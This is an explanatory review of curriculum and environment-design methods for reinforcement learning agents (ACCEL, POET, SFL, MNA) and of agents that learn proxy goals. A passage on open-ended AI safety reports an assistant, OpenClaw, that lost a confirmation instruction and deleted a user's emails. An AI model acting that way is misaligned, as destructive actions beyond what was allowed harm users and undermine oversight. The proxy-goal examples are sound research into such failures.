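In the main maze experiment, ACCEL's agents succeeded in 90% of attempts across 12 kinds of unseen maze, compared with 71% for robust replay, 62% for domain randomization and 39% for PAIRED. The PAIRED figure came from earlier experiments with different limits on the number of walls, so that comparison is less direct. All the agents trained on grids 15 cells wide. In mazes 51 cells wide, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for robust replay. In mazes 101 cells wide, no method's agents succeeded more than 8% of the time.

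To isolate the effect of editing, Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced each edited level with an extra random one. After 10,000 updates, the success rate was 58%, compared with 79% with random edits. Using reinforcement learning to choose the edits gave 74%, so random editing worked at least as well as a learned editor.

Successful ACCEL agents solved mazes by roughly following the wall on their left, and Jiang and colleagues had earlier seen robust replay produce an agent that roughly followed the wall on its right. Wall-following works in mazes much larger than the training ones, but it depends on the walls being connected, and an agent using it could miss a goal in the middle of an open room. An agent can therefore have a high success rate on new mazes while relying on a fixed habit that suits only some kinds of maze.

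The other main experiment used a simulated two-legged walker on ground with stumps, pits, stairs and rough patches. Averaged over six test terrains, ACCEL's return was 203, compared with 103 for robust replay and −3 for PAIRED. When ACCEL started from random terrain instead of easy terrain, its return was 141, so more than half of its advantage over robust replay came from the easy start. In the mazes, starting from random levels lowered ACCEL's success rate only from 90% to 88%.

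Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that the weaker methods trained on too many terrains that were useless for learning. An agent loses 100 points for falling, so one that encounters mostly impassable ground may learn to stay upright without trying to move forward. This disposition would come from the choice of levels, since all the agents had the same reward function.

The ranking of these methods is not settled. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) kept the buffer, the ranking and the staleness term but scored each level by how much practice on it would change the student's network. The algorithm makes a trial update and divides the squared size of the change in the network's parameters by the learning rate. For a small step straight up the gradient, this approximately equals the improvement in the training objective on that level. In the paper's mazes, PACE had a success rate of 96.4%,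 averaged over the middle half of the results. Original replay did best among the older methods, with 80.8%, ahead of robust replay and ACCEL. In Craftax, a larger survival game, robust replay was the strongest of the older methods, and PACE again did better. The random mazes in this comparison contained about 74 walls on average, while Parker-Holder and colleagues had placed at most 60, so editing may have had less to add.

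### What random sampling and editing can reach

Replay can change how often the student trains on a level, but it cannot add levels that the generator never produces. It can still have a large effect. Jiang and colleagues found that the mazes in the replay buffer were far more complex than the average random maze, and that their solutions grew longer over training.

Rare structures become much rarer as levels get bigger. If a random generator puts a wall in each cell of a maze with probability 1/4, an obstacle that needs walls in ten particular cells appears with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. The key mazes on which PAIRED failed in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* pose the same problem, since only a small fraction of random ones force the student to fetch the key instead of walking around the locked door. Replay worked in small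 mazes but failed in larger ones.

Editing can add the same ten walls a few at a time instead of needing them all to appear at once, but the intermediate mazes must score well enough to stay in the buffer. If the first nine walls make no difference to the student and only the tenth closes the gap, the score can't guide the search until the end, and editing loses much of its advantage.

Successive edits create *lineages*, in which each level is a slightly altered copy of its parent. Parker-Holder and colleagues tested four saved versions of the student on one lineage of mazes. All four could solve the 27th generation, but only the two most recent did well on the 63rd. The mazes had become harder as the student improved. Related levels can also discourage simple habits. In one family, three mazes looked similar from the starting position but required the agent to go in different directions,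 so always turning the same way would fail in at least one.

A buffer can also become too narrow when many of its levels descend from the same few originals. An experiment in a small grid world with deadly lava compared a buffer of 4,000 levels and no new random ones with a buffer of 10,000 that took a new random level 10% of the time. In the smaller buffer, descendants of just ten original levels made up a much larger share of the highest-scoring levels, and the agents trained with it did worse in tests. Because the setups differed in both buffer size and the supply of new levels, the comparison does not show which mattered more.

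The direction of a lineage also depends on which edits the designer allows. In the walker experiment, each edit changed one of eight numbers slightly, for example by raising the maximum stump height by 0.2. Such edits can enlarge the known obstacles or combine them in new ways, but they cannot add a new kind of obstacle. When training included no stairs, ACCEL's agents succeeded on 44% to 73% of test terrains with stumps, pits or rough ground and on 12% of those with stairs. Stairs were also the agents' weakest terrain when training included them, so the missing edits explain only part of the difference.

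In the lava world the editor could only add or remove obstacles, but in the mazes it could also move the goal. This difference could be decisive for a mouse that learns to run to the corner instead of to the cheese. If the editor can change the walls but not the position of the cheese, every descendant of a maze with cheese in the corner will also have it there, so no level in that lineage will distinguish running to the cheese from running to the corner.

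## How POET evolves environments and agents in pairs

ACCEL edits levels to train one student on all of them. POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), an earlier method from Uber AI Labs, also makes new levels by changing old ones, but it gives each level its own agent. A run therefore produces a collection of levels and agents, and no agent has to cope with every level. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) wanted an *open-ended* process, one that keeps inventing and solving new problems, as natural evolution does.

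### The loop and its thresholds

A run starts with one pair, consisting of flat ground and an agent with random network weights. POET then creates new levels by mutating existing ones, trains each agent on its own level, and periodically tests whether agents from other levels would do better there.

The agents are simulated two-legged walkers with motors at the hips and knees. A small neural network controls each one, using ten distance readings and 14 measurements of the walker's posture and motion. At every time step the walker earns

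130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in body angle) − 0.00035 × (motor torque),

or −100 if it falls, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends at the finish line or after 2,000 steps. An agent solves a level by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230.

As in ACCEL's walker experiment, eight numbers describe each level's stumps, gaps, stairs and roughness, and mutation changes some of them slightly. A stored random seed determines the level's remaining details.

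Only a level whose agent scores at least 200 can have offspring. Each child level starts with a copy of its parent's agent, and POET rejects the child unless that agent scores between 50 and 300 on it. POET then tries the other agents on the child level, keeps the best one and applies the same limits again, in case the level is already too easy for one of them.

The algorithm ranks the remaining children by novelty, which is the average distance between a child's description and its five nearest neighbours among all the levels admitted so far. In the main experiments, POET kept 20 active levels and removed the oldest pairs to make room.

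Training uses an *evolution strategy*. The algorithm makes n = 512 random changes εᵢ to an agent's parameters θ, scores each altered agent on the level, and updates the parameters by

θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σ E(θ + σεᵢ) · εᵢ,

where E is the score, σ sets the size of the changes and α is the learning rate. Changes that led to higher scores count for more.

To find a transfer for a level, POET tests every other agent on it, both as the agent is and after one training update there. The best candidate replaces the level's current agent if it scores higher. POET made about 19,000 such attempts in each of the three main runs, and roughly half ended in a replacement.

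### A better gait by way of another level

In *POET*, Wang, Stanley and Clune (2019) followed one agent through two transfers. On flat ground, the agent had learned to move forward without fully standing up. This gait scored 298, well above the 230 needed to solve the level. At iteration 400, the flat level produced a child level with small stumps. A copy of the agent often stumbled there and scored 207.

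The copy eventually learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. By iteration 1,175 it scored 304 on its own level and 311 on flat ground, so it replaced the crouching agent there. Further training on flat ground made the upright gait faster and raised the agent's score to 349. Without transfer, the crouching agent reached only 309 after 3,000 iterations.

The crouching gait was a local optimum, so training found no series of small improvements that led from it to the upright gait. Its regret on flat ground was at least 349 − 298 = 51, but a teacher that chose environments by regret could have kept sending the agent back to flat ground without changing its gait. Stumps made standing upright worthwhile, and transfer brought the upright gait back to flat ground.

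### Tests against more direct training

Wang and colleagues tested whether agents needed such detours by training new agents from scratch, with the same evolution strategy, on levels that POET had created and solved. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a level with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. POET's agents scored above 230 on all three.

The new agents learned to walk forward and then freeze in front of difficult obstacles. One lowered a foot into a gap and balanced there until time ran out. POET's agents, which had the same reward function but trained on other levels first, learned to cross the obstacles. The weaker agents in ACCEL's walker experiment may also have learned to freeze because of the penalty for falling.

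A stronger comparison used a direct-path curriculum, which started on flat ground and raised the obstacle settings slightly towards those of the target level each time the agent scored 200. It had as many training updates as POET had used on the target and its ancestors. Wang and colleagues graded targets by how many of three conditions they met: stumps at least 2.4 high, gaps at least 6 wide, and roughness of at least 4.5. The direct curriculum often solved targets that met one condition, but it failed on those that met two or three.

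These comparisons favour POET because every target was a level it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee a solution to a level chosen in advance. Their test of transfer avoids this problem by comparing what complete runs created and solved. Without transfer, POET solved no levels that met all three conditions, whereas with transfer it took an average of 2,178 iterations to solve such a level after creating it.

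### Enhanced POET

The original novelty measure depended on a designer's list of obstacles. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, replaced it with one based on how agents rank on each level. The algorithm tests all current and archived agents on a level, clips extreme scores, and converts the scores to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two levels is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks.

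Suppose three agents score 280, 220 and 160 on one level, 200, 140 and 80 on a second, and 80, 140 and 200 on a third. The second level is harder than the first, but the agents rank in the same order on both, so the distance between the two levels is zero. The third level reverses the order, and its distance from the first is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41.

This rule favours levels that reveal new differences between agents. In the earlier mouse and cheese example, it could favour mazes that separate a mouse that heads for the cheese from one that heads for the corner, but only if the population already contained both kinds. If every agent headed for the corner, their ranks would not reveal that shared habit.

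Enhanced POET also generates richer terrain, using a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add nodes and connections to this network. Transfer is also stricter, because a candidate must beat the best of the current agent's last five scores both before and after a training update. In tests on the original terrain, this reduced the replacement rate from 50% to 22% and the computation by about a fifth. The new novelty measure, tested separately, needed 82% more computation than the hand-designed one to produce similar levels.

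To measure continuing progress, Wang and colleagues counted the new levels that a run created and eventually solved. A level counted only if it was neither too easy nor too hard when tested against all the agents produced so far. Original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, as the algorithm ran out of new combinations of obstacles. Enhanced POET's count was still rising at 60,000, though more slowly after 30,000. Direct training and a curriculum that gradually raised the terrain from flat to full height both failed on every level sampled from late in the runs.

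### Specialists and regret

A rising count does not mean that any one agent is becoming more versatile. Wang and colleagues tested the agents from the first 80 levels of an Enhanced POET run on all 80 levels, and no agent could solve all or most of them. The agents generally did poorly on levels created much later than their own and had only limited success on earlier ones.

Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, found similar specialisation when they adapted POET to a dungeon game in which an agent had to carry a key to a door while monsters chased it. No agent ever took over every level, as a true generalist would have, which would have ended transfers. Most transfers were between similar levels. Even so, in the runs that filtered out levels that were too easy or too hard, between 39% and 75% of solved levels had involved a transfer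 between different kinds of level. Removing the filter made the levels much more alike and reduced the share that agents solved.

POET therefore rewards skills that carry over, but only one level at a time. Suppose the best possible score on each of two courses is 300:

| Agent | Score on gaps | Score on stumps | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap specialist | 300 | 50 | 250 |
| Stump specialist | 50 | 300 | 250 |
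| Generalist | 230 | 230 | 70 |

Minimax regret selects the generalist, whereas POET's transfer rule keeps the two specialists because each has the higher score on its own course. Together the specialists have no regret on either course, as long as something assigns the right agent to each. On an unfamiliar course, it may be unclear which agent to use. A transferred agent also trains only on its new course, so nothing preserves the abilities it needed on the old one.

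*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* presents this as a trade-off. POET's specialists may solve levels that ACCEL's single agent cannot, but they may also overfit to their own levels. In the walker environment, ACCEL produced levels about as complex as POET's with far less computation. Jiang adds that POET's novelty bonus explicitly pushes the obstacle settings towards high values, whereas ACCEL's levels become complex only because the search favours high regret.

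In *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) independently tested POET on walkers whose leg sizes evolved along with their controllers. They compared it with a hand-made curriculum that rotated through flat ground, pits, rough ground, stumps and stairs, spending five generations on each. POET's walkers did better on flat ground and on levels close to those they had trained on, but worse on the hardest unfamiliar levels.

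Stensby and colleagues suggest that rapid rotation forced walkers to be careful, since failing on one of the five levels would probably remove them from the population. These walkers were more robust but scored lower on easy ground. The POET runs were too short to reach very difficult levels, so the experiment does not show how a longer run would compare.

### Is POET a worst-case teacher?

POET pushes towards harder terrain, but it rejects any level on which the best available agent scores below 50. A worst-case teacher would choose a course that no agent can cross, so this admission rule does not fit Dennis and colleagues' description of POET as a population of worst-case adversaries. They do mention the manually chosen threshold, and they criticise the computation wasted on levels that POET discards.

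The original paper gives two inconsistent rules for how POET chooses among the levels that pass, neither based on regret. In the main text, POET gives priority to the levels with the lowest scores, which would be a worst-case preference within the limits, but in the pseudocode it ranks them by novelty, as Enhanced POET does.

The limits can also admit a level with an impossible obstacle. If a walker earns 170 points before falling into a gap that no walker could cross, its score is 170 − 100 = 70, which is within the accepted range. If the best policy is to stop at the edge and keep the 170 points, the walker's regret is 100, so a regret teacher might choose the level too. Training on the level would then reward stopping at the edge. POET at least prevents the level from having offspring, because the agent paired with it cannot reach a score of 200.

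### The difficulty of steering open-ended search

POET's designers choose the reward, the thresholds and the possible mutations, but not which levels or skills will emerge. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) compares this role to regulating an economy. It distinguishes the designer's aim, the incentives built into the search, and the incentives that the resulting agents act on. For example, biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction but produced humans with desires such as hunger, which can now lead to obesity. POET's preference for novel levels of moderate difficulty is likewise only an indirect way to obtain useful skills.

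Ecoffet and colleagues do not conclude that such searches are uncontrollable. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but releasing cane toads in Australia caused ecological damage and failed to control the pests they were meant to eat. The team also argues that some divergence may be desirable, since much of what people value goes beyond maximising reproduction. The human example shows that divergence can turn out well, but gives little reason to expect that it usually will.

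They propose testing control directly. Researchers could copy a run partway through, continue the copies with different random seeds, and measure how far the results diverge. They could also change the physical constants in POET's simulator to see whether its walkers still cope. The team offers few confident recommendations because there is little evidence.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) make a stronger argument in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They define an open-ended system as one that always goes on to produce something harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning about it. An observer who keeps watching can predict better, but a safety test passed at one stage may not cover what the system produces later.

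This argument applies only partly to POET. The original POET produced little new once it had exhausted its few types of obstacle, so the designer's choice of possible levels did limit what it could produce. That limit may be much looser in later systems where language models write the environments. Sheth and colleagues also contrast open-ended systems with reinforcement learning, in which a fixed reward helps observers predict behaviour. POET combines the two, since its agents maximise a fixed reward on levels that nobody chose in advance.

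Some of their evidence concerns memory failure rather than a search for novelty. In one incident, an assistant called OpenClaw lost an instruction to ask for confirmation first and began deleting a user's emails. This shows that a long-running agent can lose a safety constraint.

Supporters of open-ended methods reply that they can also make agents more robust by generating varied and difficult tests. Sheth and colleagues agree but argue that safety analysis is still needed, because a system can fail in new ways outside the tested conditions. Another objection is that safety constraints may be ineffective or may prevent useful discoveries. Sheth and colleagues answer that they want risks examined early, without broad restrictions on development. In Enhanced POET, Wang and colleagues consider the uncertainty worth accepting because their runs produced skills that direct training could not.

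Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour known to be safe and limiting how much each new product can differ from earlier ones. POET's thresholds already limit how difficult a new level can be for the current agents. But the thresholds are based only on the agent's score, which can be the same whether the agent earned it safely or through harmful behaviour that the reward function does not penalise.

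## What practical scores select and how robust the agents become

True regret is usually impossible to calculate, so the student practises on the levels with the highest estimated regret, even when it has little left to learn from them.

### What the usual estimates favour

Rutherford and colleagues tested MaxMC and positive value loss, the two estimates that robust replay and ACCEL normally use. They used JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot must reach a goal in a cluttered area 11 metres square without hitting anything. The robot senses obstacles by measuring distances with beams of light, so it never sees the whole map.

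The team took the best agent trained by replay with MaxMC and ran it on random levels. They collected 2,500 of these levels, spread evenly over ten bins by success rate. The agent then played every level again in ten parallel runs, and they compared each level's score with its success rate, p, and its learnability, p(1−p).

On solvable levels, an accurate estimate of regret should fall as the success rate rises, because an agent that always reaches the goal has little left to gain. But MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, and it did not correlate with learnability. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that many mastered levels scored as high as levels the agent solved about half the time.

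Rutherford and colleagues suspect the cause is poor value prediction. Both estimates rely on the student's value function, and when the student observes only part of a level, situations that look the same can lead to very different returns. Suppose success is worth 1, and the value function predicts 0.7 on two levels that look alike. The student always solves the first and has never solved the second, although it is solvable. MaxMC subtracts the prediction from the student's best past return, which gives 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for the first level and 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 for the second. The true regrets are 0 and 1, so MaxMC ranks the levels in the wrong order.

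The levels stored during training showed the same problem. Averaged over training, the student's success rate on the levels in replay's buffer was 84% with MaxMC and 85% with positive value loss. In ACCEL's buffer, the rates were 97% and 94%. Mean learnability was only 0.01 to 0.02, out of a maximum of 0.25, and was also very low among the 50 highest-scoring levels. Random levels had a mean learnability of 0.01, so by this measure the buffers were hardly better than no selection. The buffers did tend to exclude impossible levels, which may partly explain why the success rate on random levels was lower, at 69%.

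Much of the training therefore reinforced behaviour the student had already mastered. In JaxNav, the student loses a little reward at every step and whenever it passes close to an obstacle. On a level it always solves, it can still learn to drive faster or stay farther from obstacles, but training on that level does not correct habits that make it fail elsewhere.

### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues proposed a method that measures success directly instead of relying on the value function. *Sampling for Learnability*, or SFL, repeats the following cycle, here with its default settings:

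1. It generates 5,000 random levels and runs the current policy on each for 2,000 steps, without training on them.
2. It calculates the student's success rate p on each level, and from that the level's learnability.
3. It keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability.
4. The student trains for 50 updates on batches of 256 levels, half of them drawn from the kept levels and half newly generated.

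In JaxNav, agents trained only on the 100 levels that SFL selected, which had a mean success rate of 59% and a mean learnability of 0.22. Scoring levels requires extra play, but this adds little time on simulators that can run thousands of levels in parallel. In mazes, scoring took 2.2 seconds of each cycle and training took 35 seconds. Scoring would take much longer with a slow simulator or a physical robot.

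SFL gives no priority to levels the student never solves, even solvable ones, because their learnability is zero. It can also miss levels the student solves very rarely. If the student succeeds 2% of the time and gets ten attempts, it has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of failing all ten. The newly generated half of each batch still gives the student some practice on such levels, but the JaxNav version didn't include that half.

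A comparison with near-perfect regret suggests that this omission did little harm in JaxNav. Rutherford and colleagues kept SFL's procedure but changed the score to 1 − p, which is highest on levels the student never solves, and filtered out unsolvable levels. On the remaining levels, this score closely matches true regret. The resulting agents did about as well as SFL's, so replay and ACCEL seem to be weak because they estimate regret poorly, not because they aim to maximise it. Without the filter, the score worked badly because it favoured impossible levels.

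Swapping scores between methods supported this conclusion. Replay and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC, and SFL got worse when it used positive value loss. Another version of SFL gave the same score to every level that the student solved sometimes but not always. It did worse than the original but still beat the older adaptive methods in JaxNav and in XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world with millions of rule sets. Excluding the mastered and never-solved levels therefore accounts for part of SFL's advantage.

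SFL's score applies only to tasks that end in either success or failure. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) extends it to other tasks by using the variance of the student's returns, which equals p(1−p) when returns are 0 or 1. The extension assumes a deterministic environment, where the variance can come only from the student's own choices.

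Monette and colleagues also addressed a gap in the theory, since earlier guarantees hold only if training reaches an equilibrium. Their teacher learns a probability for each stored level and gets a bonus for spreading these probabilities out. They proved that, when the score is true regret, training approaches a point where small changes to the student or the teacher bring almost no improvement. This guarantee is weaker than minimax regret, because a large change to the policy might still help. The version they tested relaxed some of the proof's assumptions and outperformed earlier methods in two of three environments.

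### Testing agents on their own worst levels

Researchers had usually tested these methods on a few hand-designed mazes. Rutherford and colleagues argued that such mazes are arbitrary and do not test the main promise of regret-based training, which is good performance in the worst solvable cases. They instead sample 10,000 random solvable levels and run the agent ten times on each. They then rerun the agent on the α% of levels where it did worst and report the success rate from the new runs only. This is a version of *conditional value at risk*, which measures the average outcome in the worst cases.

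The second set of runs is necessary because some levels look bad only by chance. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has a 50% chance of success on each of 2,000 levels and attempts each level four times. On the quarter of levels where it did worst, its success rate is about 19% in those attempts but about 50% in fresh attempts at the same levels.

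In JaxNav, all the methods had similar average success over the full set of levels, but SFL's agents did better on their worst levels across a wide range of α. In standard mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed tests, but SFL was significantly better on the worst random levels. When four robots navigated the same area, replay and ACCEL did not beat domain randomization, while SFL beat all of them.

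The test can find only weaknesses that the random generator exposes. If a structure appears in one in a million random levels, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including it. An agent could therefore score well at every α and still fail whenever it meets that structure.

### A score based on missed opportunities

A January 2026 paper, *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, returns to the student's value function but uses it differently. Its score, *maximised negative advantage* (MNA), looks for moments when the student reached a promising position and then wasted it. After k steps from some point t in an episode, the rewards so far plus the predicted return from there come to

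Qₖ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ).

The estimated regret over n steps is the highest of these values minus the last one:

max(Q₀, Q₁, …, Qₙ) − Qₙ.

In a deterministic environment with accurate predictions, the best policy can earn at least the highest value, because it can copy the student's actions up to that point and then continue as the student normally would. MNA averages the result over all the steps of the episode and over different values of n, with less weight on larger values of n.

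Suppose a student in a maze starts with a predicted return of 0.5, reaches a junction where the prediction is 0.8, and takes a wrong turn that lowers the prediction to 0.1. Ignoring discounting, the estimate from the start is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Positive value loss would be close to zero because the episode went worse than predicted.

An overoptimistic value function could make an impossible level look like a missed opportunity, so MNA sets the score to zero if the student has never solved the level. Like SFL, it therefore ignores solvable levels that the student always fails.

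The paper tested MNA in standard mazes, in mazes that require a key, and in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes into storage places. The table gives success rates on hand-designed test levels, averaged over eight training runs:

| Method and score | Standard mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL, learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
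| Replay, positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| Replay, MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| Replay, MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| Dynamic generation, MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

In the key mazes, replay with either of the older estimates did worse than randomization. Changing only the score to MNA raised replay's success rate to 84%, so the choice of score largely determined whether the agents learned to use keys reliably.

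Sokoban is an important exception, because ACCEL did much better there with MaxMC than with MNA. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, since a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, and many of the solvable ones are hard. The paper suggests that MaxMC may work better in such tasks. Its preference for levels the student can already solve could be useful there. SFL almost completely failed in Sokoban, possibly because it keeps a fixed number of levels. If the student solves very few of the sampled levels, the remaining places are filled with levels the student has never solved.

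The last row of the table combines MNA with *dynamic environment generation*, or DEGen. Like PAIRED, DEGen has a teacher that learns by reinforcement, but the teacher builds each maze while the student explores it. The teacher fills in new squares as they come into the student's view and cannot change them afterwards. It receives part of its reward at each stage instead of a single score for the finished maze, which makes it easier to learn which choices were useful. It also doesn't have to build areas the student never sees. A teacher that used the same score but built each maze in advance produced agents with success rates of only 34% in standard mazes and 8% in key mazes.

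DEGen's advantage grew with the size of the training mazes. After training on key mazes 17 cells wide, DEGen's agents had a success rate of 78% and agents from replay with MNA had 77%. At 21 cells, DEGen's success rate was 80%, while replay's fell to 43% and ACCEL's to 31%. However, the methods had equal numbers of student updates but different computing times. In the smaller mazes, DEGen took about 26 hours per run and replay took 7. DEGen also requires designers to know which parts of the environment the student observes, which would be harder to determine in a three-dimensional game or on a real robot.

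### Adaptive selection or just an easy start?

Much of ACCEL's advantage with the two-legged walker came from starting on easy levels. In October 2026, Gilewicz and colleagues published a benchmark to separate the effect of easy levels from that of adaptive selection. They trained five kinds of simulated four-legged robot with 14 curricula, running each combination five times, for 350 runs in total. Eight numbers described each terrain's slope, stairs, bumps, gaps and blocks. A difficulty setting, d, scaled these features from flat ground at d = 0 to their full size at d = 1. A robot succeeded if it covered a set distance without falling.

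Two control methods ignored the student's performance. Easy randomization always trained at difficulty d = 0.1, and mixed randomization chose d at random between 0 and 1 for each terrain. Ordinary randomization trained at full difficulty. The benchmark also included a terrain curriculum common in legged robotics, which adapts to the student without estimating regret. It raises a terrain's difficulty by 0.1 when at least half of the attempts succeed, and lowers it when the robots cover less than half the distance they were told to cover.

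The main tests used 2,048 random terrains at d = 0.25 and a set of held-out terrains, such as regular stairs, trenches and waves, that no method had trained on. The team also measured success on the worst quarter of the random terrains, using separate attempts to select and score them. These are the results for two of the robots, Unitree's Go1 and Google's Barkour:

| Method | Go1: random | Go1: worst quarter | Go1: held-out | Barkour: random | Barkour: worst quarter | Barkour: held-out |
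|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary randomization | 34.9% | 27.4% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 13.4% | 22.3% |
| Easy randomization | 61.6% | 60.4% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 48.4% | 28.3% |
| Mixed randomization | 61.2% | 59.7% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 25.1% | 34.2% |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 60.9% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 51.9% | 42.8% |
| Robust replay, positive value loss | 45.9% | 41.1% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 21.7% | 37.0% |
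| Robust replay, learnability | 45.1% | 39.9% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 19.4% | 45.2% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 50.1% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 45.4% | 38.3% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 20.5% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 14.6% | 27.1% |

On random terrain, easy levels explain most of the gains. Easy randomization did about as well as the terrain curriculum and better than ACCEL, including on the worst quarter. It also did better than ordinary randomization at full difficulty. On the Go1, easy randomization solved 13.2% of new full-difficulty terrains after training only at d = 0.1, while ordinary randomization solved only 3.9% despite training on exactly that distribution.

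The adaptive methods had a clearer advantage on held-out terrain. For Barkour, easy randomization and the terrain curriculum were almost equal on random terrain, but on held-out terrain the curriculum scored 42.8% and easy randomization 28.3%. In the held-out tests, all three forms of randomization were significantly worse than the best adaptive method on four of the five robots. The exception was W01-TEK, on which mixed randomization was among the best methods.

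Two of the benchmark's methods also allow a direct comparison of scores, since they used the same replay buffer and differed only in the score. On held-out terrain, learnability had the higher average on all five robots, although the difference was under one percentage point on two of them. On random terrain, positive value loss was slightly ahead on four of the five. This may be because the value function received terrain measurements that the policy did not, which should reduce the prediction errors that Rutherford and colleagues suspected in JaxNav. The benchmark did not remove these measurements to test this explanation.

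Scoring attempts counted towards each method's budget, so replay and ACCEL had about a fifth less training than randomization. The agents on Go1 and Barkour were still improving when training stopped, so more training might change the rankings. The significance tests did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

### When the extra selection is worthwhile

The strongest case for adaptive selection is a task where the levels that teach an essential skill are rare. In the key mazes, randomization reached 52%, while the three methods using MNA reached 84% to 93%. The quadruped results suggest that a better choice of random levels might have closed part of this gap, but the maze experiments tried only one form of randomization.

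Selection adds less when random levels already provide enough useful practice. When Rutherford and colleagues tested agents in mazes with at most 30 walls instead of 60, all the methods did about equally well even on their worst levels. SFL kept its advantage in JaxNav at half the usual obstacle density, probably because steering the robot is hard even in open space. Monette and colleagues also describe randomization as competitive in simple environments but weaker in complex ones.

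A developer with a new environment cannot yet rely on these rankings to choose a method. On the held-out terrain, a different curriculum had the highest average on each of the five robots. A version of PAIRED in which the two students imitate each other was best for Boston Dynamics' Spot, with a success rate of 23.2%, but it succeeded only 0.1% of the time on Unitree's Go2.

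## Whether regret curricula prevent the learning of wrong goals

The tests described so far mostly measured how often agents succeed, and an agent with the wrong goal can do well on them. In principle, a regret teacher should find the mazes that expose a corner-seeking mouse even if the designers never thought of the corner as a problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a version of this claim and tested it in three grid worlds.

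### Earlier demonstrations of wrong goals

CoinRun was one of several games in which Langosco and colleagues produced skilful agents that pursued the wrong goal. In another, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner still ran to that corner when the team moved the cheese. The team then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random inside a region around the corner, and varied the size of the region. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A little variety in training may leave a proxy goal in place.

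In a third game, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random places, so location gave no clue. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had not settled whether the reward depended on colour or shape, so the outcome depended on which feature was easier for the network to use. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt a proxy when it is simpler to learn than the intended goal or comes with more frequent feedback.

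Shah and colleagues found a case where pursuing the wrong goal was worse than doing nothing. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, and during training an expert bot visited them in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the team substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed it too and repeatedly lost reward, even though its input included the rewards it had just received. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

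An agent's own progress can also put it in an unfamiliar situation. In another of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became competent, it cleared nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long period before it learned to leave some standing. The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues about evaluating arithmetic expressions, each of which included questions about two unknown values. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknown values, its first response was "What's 6?"

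More varied training solved the problem in CoinRun and in the grid world with monsters and shields, but in both cases the researchers already knew what to vary. A regret teacher would be more useful if it could find levels that reveal a proxy goal no one had identified.

### Average return and worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. A level is distinguishing by a margin C if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return under the intended goal. Other policies that are optimal for the proxy goal may not fall short. For example, suppose the proxy goal is to reach the corner and the intended goal is to reach the cheese. If walls block the way to the corner, every policy is optimal for the proxy goal, including one that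 goes to the cheese.

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing, or "ordinary". The risk is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. Training rarely finds an exact optimum, so the theorems cover any policy within a small margin ε of it.

When returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, near-optimal average return in training does not rule out learning the proxy goal. Some policy within ε of the best training average pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best intended return there. The proof uses a policy that is optimal for the proxy on every level but does badly under the intended goal on the distinguishing levels. This policy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its training average is at most α below the best.

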